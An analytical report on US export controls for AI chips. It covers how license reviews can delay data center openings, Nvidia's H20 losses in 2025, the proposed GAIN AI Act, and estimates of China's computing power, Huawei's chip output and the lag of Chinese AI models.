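An order begins with allocation, when the chip designer decides which customers will get the chips it plans to make. In a shortage, a customer's place in line can matter more than the price it offers. The order then passes through the foundry, the packaging plant and the server maker before the machines ship. Packaging joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's data center chips mostly rely on a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS.

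Meanwhile, the data center operator acquires land, arranges a power connection and puts up the building. Technicians can begin installation only when they have both the servers and a powered room to put them in.

Licensing and manufacturing can both be slow. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, mentions manufacturing lead times of more than twelve months for some products. To secure supply, Nvidia sometimes pays premiums or deposits, or places early orders for components that it cannot cancel.

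Buildings and power can take longer still. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia called expanding them "a complex, multi-year process". That month it agreed to guarantee leases for OpenAI at a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio. The site needs no export license, but Nvidia doesn't expect the first of nine data centers there to enter service until its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, about 17 months after the agreement.

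### A formula for the delay

Count the months from the day the seller applies for a license, and assume that manufacture could have started that day if no license had been necessary. Let S be the month when the site has power, R the review time, and M the time it takes to make and deliver the chips. Then:

Deployment delay = max(S, R + M) − max(S, M)

"Max" means the larger of the two numbers. The first term is the month when both the site and the chips are ready, and the second is the month when both would have been ready without a review. The formula leaves out installation because it takes equally long with or without a review.

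Suppose the site has power in month 18 and the chips take nine months to make and deliver after approval. A two-month review brings the chips to the site in month 11, seven months before the power, so it causes no delay. A 12-month review brings them in month 21:

max(18, 12 + 9) − max(18, 9) = 21 − 18 = 3 months

This project has nine months of slack (18 − 9). A review of up to nine months does not delay the opening, but each additional month delays it by a month.

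The result also depends on what the seller does while it waits for approval. If it makes the chips before approval and needs only one more month to ship them, even the 12-month review causes no delay. If it gives the production slot to another customer, the buyer has to wait for a new one. The table uses an assumed wait of six months after approval.

| What the seller does | Review (months) | Chips arrive in month | Deployment delay |
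|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the chips after approval | 2 | 11 | None |
| Makes the chips after approval | 12 | 21 | 3 months |
| Makes the chips before approval | 12 | 13 | None |
| Gives the slot away | 2 | 17 | None |
| Gives the slot away | 12 | 27 | 9 months |

Making chips before BIS decides on the license is fairly safe for the seller if they are a standard product such as the B200, because it can sell them elsewhere if BIS refuses. It is riskier with a chip designed for one country. But when chips are scarce, the seller has a reason to put customers who don't need a license ahead of a buyer under review, which may then lose its slot.

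A license review can delay a data center's construction as well as the delivery of its chips. If a bank will not lend until the operator has a license, and the review takes 12 months, an 18-month construction project ends in month 30 instead of month 18. Deployment is then delayed by the full 12 months, even though the chips could have arrived in month 21. Smaller companies are the most exposed to this because they already have trouble financing large projects.

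If a site already has power, any time spent waiting for a license delays it. Some Malaysian companies may have had a room ready and servers waiting in the seller's warehouse when BIS introduced its license requirement in November 2026. If shipping takes one month, a two-month review makes such a company wait three months for its servers instead of one.

### The H20 in 2025

A sudden license requirement can cost a supplier money on chips it has already made, as happened with the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Five days later, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity. Mobile World Live reported that the government's stated reason was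 the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

Nvidia already had finished chips and parts on order. On May 28, Nvidia (2025) reported a resulting charge of $4.5 billion, which was less than it first estimated. The charge cut its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of what it sold, from 71.3% to 61.0% for the quarter.

The lost sales were larger. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the license requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the next quarter, for a total of about $10.5 billion in less than four months.

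Nvidia recovered a little by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the quarter to July, according to its quarterly report, reproduced by Equibles. The sales let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge. Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, had thought Nvidia was unlikely to sell the H20 in other markets because of the chip's limited computing speed, which he put at 14% of the H100's.

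Marine Link reported that after the government promised licenses in July, Nvidia hoped to start deliveries soon, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials confirmed that they would allow the sales. The licenses came in August, at least 114 days after the April notice. For most of that time, government policy blocked the sales. After the policy was reversed on July 14, the paperwork took at least 18 more days.

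Officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. By late August, they had not published a regulation requiring this, and Nvidia had not shipped any chips under the licenses.

| Quarter ended | H20 sales | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | License required from April 9 |
| July 2025 | About $650 million | No sales to customers in China |
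| October 2025 | About $50 million | Licenses granted, but few orders |

The October figure comes from VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's call with investors. On that call, finance chief Colette Kress said that large purchase orders never came. According to TrendForce, she blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China. A 15% share of the roughly $60 million Nvidia earned under the August licenses would be about $9 million, a tiny fraction of what the April requirement had cost the company.

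Faster licensing in July might have saved some sales. China's internet regulator did not summon Nvidia over the H20 until July 31, so licenses issued soon after July 14 could have let the first shipments through. It is impossible to know how many sales this would have saved, because Beijing could have stopped the remaining shipments. In its August 2026 report, Nvidia blamed Chinese government restrictions for its failure to sell the remaining stock.

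Nvidia would have had to book foundry time, memory and packaging again to restart H20 production, but it has not disclosed in these results and reports what that would have cost or how long it would have taken. On the nine-month schedule used above, chips ordered in August 2025 would have arrived in May 2026, when BIS was already approving sales of the much faster H200. A supplier has little reason to restart production of a chip that may be obsolete or restricted again by the time it is ready. Nvidia has warned investors more generally that licensing "may not be resolved before significant business opportunities evaporate".

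Nvidia took a similar but smaller loss on the H200, with a $0.4 billion charge for excess stock and commitments in the first half of its fiscal 2027. The company also said it had been unable to pass any of the 25% tariff on to customers, so it paid the government's share of H200 sales out of its own revenue.

All these figures measure the supplier's loss. Nobody has published how many Chinese data centers had power and empty racks while they waited for H20s, so the deployment delay is unknown.

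### Whether blocked exports free chips for American buyers

Supporters of export controls often argue that a chip China cannot buy becomes available to an American company. That depends first on when the government acts. Before production starts, the chip designer can use the foundry and packaging capacity for another product that needs the same manufacturing lines and memory. After the chips are made, the designer has to find another buyer who wants them.

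The H20 controls came too late to free much capacity, and the $650 million sale was a small part of what Nvidia had planned to sell in China. The 600,000 H200s reported in storage in Hong Kong are a more extreme case, although Beijing's import limits kept them there. They have the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 264,000 B200s, and they were no use to developers in the United States or China.

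Nvidia's sales in the quarter to July 2025 probably don't show that capacity moved from H20s to other chips. H20 sales fell by $4.0 billion, but total data center computing revenue fell by only 1%, to $33.8 billion, so sales of Nvidia's other computing products must have risen by about $3.7 billion. However, production of Blackwell chips was already growing, and long lead times make it unlikely that Nvidia could have used capacity from canceled H20s to finish Blackwells within one quarter.

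Over several years, capacity also depends on expected demand. Kress said in May 2025 that China's market for AI chips would grow to nearly $50 billion, according to Fortune (2025). A company that expected to serve that market would reserve more foundry and packaging capacity than one shut out of it. Keeping Chinese buyers out therefore frees fewer chips for Americans in the long run than it first seems to. The effect is probably strongest when factories are full, as they were in 2026.

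### What the GAIN AI Act would have required

In 2025 a bipartisan group of senators led by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed to put American buyers first by law. Under the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company applying to sell advanced AI chips to China or another "country of concern" would have had to certify that:

- it had offered the chips to American buyers by public notice, given them at least 15 business days to respond, and given preference to any who did
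- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip or a comparable one made in a similar way
- it could not reasonably foresee that the export would cause such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, in the following 12 months
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms

BIS would have had to deny any application without this certification. An American buyer who responded would have had another 15 business days to take "material steps" toward the purchase. The offer could therefore have delayed the seller's application by three to six weeks, which would matter only to a project without that much slack in its schedule.

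The 12-month test would have been much harder to meet. The bill counted a company's statements to investors as evidence of what it could foresee, and Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it had "certain supply constraints". If those constraints affected chips made similarly to the H200, Nvidia might have been unable to certify any H200 sale to China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* points out that the bill would also have covered many older chips. One of the bill's thresholds, a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, is less than a third of the H200's.

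The bill would also have let "trusted" American companies send chips without a license to their own data centers outside the countries of concern. To qualify, they would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and meet security and ownership conditions. This may help explain why Microsoft, which has needed licenses for its sites in the UAE, supported the bill.

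Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that because supply was limited, "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. His argument applied to all sales abroad, while the bill's priority rules covered only sales to countries of concern.

Nvidia replied that its supply was not short. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that a comment about chips being sold out had added to fears of a shortage, but was later walked back with a distinction between selling chips and renting them. Cloud companies can rent out every chip they have while Nvidia still has new ones to sell. In Nvidia's quarterly results in November 2025, Jensen Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", which is consistent with that distinction.

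The distinction also weakens the case for the bill. If data centers are full because they lack power, the right to buy more chips does not help a startup or university that has nowhere to install them. But Nvidia's reply had become less convincing by 2026, when the company acknowledged supply constraints.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act on October 9, 2025, as part of its annual defense bill, but the House version left it out. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that White House adviser David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop it. The administration feared it would interfere with selling American chips around the world. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed it, and sources expected the final defense bill to omit it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. The proposal had not become law by August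 2026, when Nvidia still described it as a possible future restriction.

Nvidia objected that the act could let private Americans "review and overturn" licensing decisions. That is partly right, since a buyer could have stopped an export by purchasing the chips but could not have forced BIS to approve one. BIS's January 2026 rule on China includes part of the act's idea. It requires sellers to certify that exports will not delay American orders, but it does not require a public offer.

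### How often licensing is the limit outside China

Most of the AI industry outside China never waits for an export license. Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for 62% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and they need no license for their American sites. Another 28% came from customers in Taiwan, many of them probably server makers that build machines for companies elsewhere. The share of chips that needed a license can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include where the chips ended up.

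Nearly everyone, however, faces the shortages. Chen's *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) reported in July that Nvidia and its rivals were still short of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing and of CoWoS packaging. Chen's *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (2026) reported that by the end of that month the strain had spread to older manufacturing processes and other packaging companies, which were raising prices. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), based on a Taiwanese news report, estimates that TSMC will be able to package 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and that it plans to double that by 2028.

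Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned in September that the memory shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes shortages across several industries to AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory, but also identifies a risk of overcapacity later.

Nvidia is buying supply and capacity far in advance. Its commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer. The goods it sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion, so at that rate the commitments would last more than three years. They will run out sooner if sales keep growing, but a company without such contracts may struggle to find capacity.

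Power is a separate limit. In June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, listed it among the industry's bottlenecks, along with chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers (Chen, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*, 2026). BIS's average review of 62 days would usually not delay a large new site that takes 18 months or more to build and connect. In Abu Dhabi, the first chips arrived seven months before the campus buildings were finished.

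Longer manufacturing times make slow reviews more harmful, though, because they leave less spare time in the schedule. If the chips in the earlier example take 14 months instead of nine, the project has only four months to spare. A six-month review, shorter than many exporters reported to CSIS, then delays the opening by two months, and a 12-month review delays it by eight. Tight supply also makes it harder to replace a lost production slot. A shortage can therefore be the main limit on the industry as a whole and still make a slow license more harmful to the buyers who need one.

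Licensing is most likely to delay companies that already have powered rooms ready for the chips, especially smaller buyers in the five countries that BIS added in November 2026. It probably delays only a small share of the computing power installed outside China, because American companies own so much of it. No public data exist on how often a data center had everything it needed except a license, so these judgments are based on the general pattern of shortages.

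Measuring how a slow license affects a data center's opening would require knowing when the seller applied, when BIS decided, when the chips arrived and when the site had power. BIS has the first two dates for each project and the companies have the others, but nobody publishes them together. The surveys of exporters covered lost sales and damaged customer relationships, which can happen even if no data center opens late. The proposed BIS Licensing Efficiency Act would reveal average review times for AI chips, but not whether the buyers' sites had power.

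## What the controls have done to Chinese AI developers

US controls have kept Nvidia's most powerful chips out of China since 2022, while in other countries a slow license occasionally holds up a data center. Beijing has also recently blocked many of the chips that Washington allows. Chinese developers have perhaps a seventh of the world's AI computing power, including what they rent abroad. Yet in December 2026 their best downloadable model was only about three months behind the leading American models.

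### How much computing power they have

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, which means dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained by every route, mostly through the end of 2025. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

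| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts. The least reliable figure, for rented chips, comes from a simulation that draws at random from a plausible range for each known project and includes an allowance for undiscovered projects. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models would need, reached nearly the same total, but the ranges are so wide that the match could partly be luck.

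Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by location, using customs records and Chinese production data. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This fits the table, where China's total without the rented chips is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk uses as the world total.

Smuggling could change assessments of the controls' effect more than any other factor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on allegations about chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on reports about sellers on China's unofficial market. The public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost nine-tenths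 of them from two cases, Megaspeed and a US indictment of Super Micro employees. To estimate the total from these allegations, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling has been detected, and it used a range of 10% to 80%.

ChinaTalk's lower figure builds on an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI also borrowed part of the method behind that estimate, so ChinaTalk's figure is not independent confirmation.

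China also seems to have fewer very large sites, which matter for training because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China may have bigger sites that outsiders have not identified, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats verified Chinese systems as a lower bound.

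### Stockpiles, rented chips and cheaper training

For several years, Chinese developers could legally buy weaker chips that Nvidia made for export. They bought about 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, before BIS restricted it in October 2023. They later bought about 1.5 million H20s. The standard measure counts those as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but this understates their usefulness for running models, because the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 at generating responses to users.

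Renting chips abroad may now be Chinese developers' largest source of computing power. Distance seems unlikely to stop them from training large models this way, because chips mostly exchange data with others at the same site during training, and the developer sends only the training data and instructions. ChinaTalk doubts that it can be done, because signals take too long to reach China. Chinese limits on moving user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than distance, and BIS's November 2026 license requirement now threatens the largest rentals.

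Developers have also reduced the arithmetic that training takes. Several leading Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A common approximation is six operations per active parameter per token. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion at a time, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

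6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Cunningham (2026) calculates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that using every parameter for every token would have taken about 33 times as much computation. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of its current model, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Cunningham estimates that training it took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did. This design helps Chinese developers do more with a small supply of chips, but it does not remove their disadvantage, because American developers can use it too.

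### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's projected 2026 output therefore comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

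High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

| Ascend chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
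| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM, and about a third depend on foreign HBM. Huawei's 950PR avoids this dependence by not using HBM. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input. This stage depends more on arithmetic and less on fast memory than writing the answer does.

US export controls limit the processors China can make by keeping SMIC, its leading foundry, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin generation fits about 224 million. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. One of its current systems has 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and it plans systems with 8,192 chips in late 2026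 and 15,488 in late 2027. The planned systems' performance will depend on keeping most traffic between neighboring chips, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million, still less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The projections depend on guesses about factory capacity and yields, but even at the extremes of the estimated ranges, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's through 2028.

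The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that wants to keep the controls, goes further and argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. That looks too strong, because a hundred times Huawei's estimated 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making this year.

### Training on domestic chips

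Chinese chips are more useful for running models than for training them. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on as many GB300s. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, because developers first test many designs on smaller versions, and they can run fewer of those tests on slower chips.

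Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on more than 50,000 domestic chips and never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. The chip memory it describes rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence that a Chinese company can train a very large model without Nvidia chips, but its scores are close to those of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and well below those of the leading models.

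DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is less clear. When it released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, DeepSeek said it had optimized the model for Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascends had been used for some of the training. "Training" can mean pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or the cheaper refinement that follows. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had refined DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). That is an advance, but none of this shows that Huawei chips were used for pre-training. Feng (2026) writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

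### DeepSeek's delays and shortages

The best-known case of a reportedly late Chinese model is DeepSeek's planned R2. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek tried to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also blames Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model. Both accounts come from outside analysts, not DeepSeek. If they are right, trying to replace Nvidia's chips caused the delay, and DeepSeek had enough Nvidia chips to fall back on. Beijing has pressed companies to use domestic chips, so Chinese policy may share the blame with US controls.

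DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a more direct account in private, while answering investors' questions for about four hours. A transcript leaked in July 2026. Liang said China trailed the United States by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power rather than talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's computing power could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters. Liang presumably meant active parameters, since the company's largest model has 1.6 trillion in total.

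The transcript is not an official statement. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round because Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that the transcript is largely genuine. But Liang was talking to people who might pay for more chips, so he had a reason to describe chips as the main problem.

A chip shortage can limit how many requests a developer can serve, as well as delay its models. Liang reportedly told the investors that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to the small V4 Flash, but only 3 to 5 trillion if all went to the larger V4 Pro. Estimated demand for DeepSeek's paid services is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding its free chat service. By these rough figures, DeepSeek could meet that demand on its Huawei chips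 only by steering most customers to the smaller model.

Liang told investors that Huawei could start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites anonymous sources who describe a data center of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

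### How far Chinese models trail

Most recent measurements compare "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. These comparisons are a fair guide to Chinese developers' progress because they make most of the leading open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

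Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI found that the gap on its index of many benchmarks has averaged four months since January 2026, about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

The measured gap depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work. Any fixed set of tests also becomes less informative as the best models approach full marks, so SemiAnalysis compares models on a different set for each period.

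Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, is missing from comparisons of open models because Alibaba did not publish its weights. Alibaba says the model rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. If so, Chinese developers trail American ones by less than Kimi's 93 days. Counting models that American companies have built but not released would make the gap larger.

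### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

A gap of three or four months is not a measure of the controls' effect, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. The gap might be small because chips matter less than supporters of the controls think, or because Chinese companies could still get foreign chips. About two-thirds of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented.

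A lack of chips is not the only possible cause of a gap. Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells, yet its open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Money matters too. American companies attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web (2026), although these figures exclude state funding and what large companies spend from their own profits. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run path of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

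How much chips matter depends partly on how much of AI's progress comes from improved algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, that better algorithms had driven most of the recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At the speeds Cunningham estimates, a run of 10^26 operations would take about three weeks on 50,000 GB300s and nearly seven months on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. The Ascend run would be slow but possible, so the controls cannot reliably keep a determined Chinese developer from training a model with that much compute.

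But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms and counts chips for experiments among the inputs. Once someone finds a better method, rivals can often copy it with far less computing power. This would explain how Chinese developers stay only a few months behind with so few chips, and why they seldom get ahead.

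The controls therefore probably slow Chinese AI, but more by limiting experiments and the number of users a company can serve than by preventing any particular model. Liang's account and the R2 story both support this. The effect on computing power is easier to see than the effect on models. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China its B30A, a Blackwell chip.

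Since January 2026, however, Beijing has caused part of the shortage. By May, BIS had approved H200s and MI325Xs for China equal to about 980,000 H100-equivalents, if the reported split between the two chips is right. That is more than Huawei's estimated output for the whole year. Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China through October would be enough to buy only about 120,000 H200s. Chinese officials were evidently willing to slow their own developers to protect a market for domestic chips.

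### Whether they speed up Chinese chipmaking

Controls on finished chips give Chinese designers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Shares in CXMT, China's largest memory maker, rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading, and the company then signed a $7 billion supply deal with ByteDance, Cunningham reports. The worldwide memory shortage would have helped CXMT even without the controls.

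These customers also help improve the product. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI developers pushed its chips to their limits and exposed the faults. Huawei had few such users while Nvidia's chips were easy to buy. DeepSeek is now helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips moving from running popular models to training new ones. It also notes that China had been building up its chip production for years before the AI boom, so the controls may have accelerated that effort but did not start it.

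Controls on HBM and lithography machines have the opposite effect, because they limit the number and quality of chips Huawei can make for its new customers. Epoch AI concludes that US controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete. For now this effect seems stronger, because Huawei sells all the chips it can make, and much of its growth in 2025 and 2026 used up foreign parts that it cannot easily replace.

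That could change in the 2030s. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for SMIC's older equipment. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. If the Chinese industry becomes larger and more experienced, that would be partly because of the controls. Until then the United States has the advantage, and how much it matters depends on how much AI advances before 2030.

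The next evidence should come in 2027, once the stockpiled HBM is gone. If Huawei maintains its chip output without it, Chinese memory production is growing faster than Epoch AI expects. If output falls while Beijing still restricts Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers will depend even more on smuggled and rented chips.
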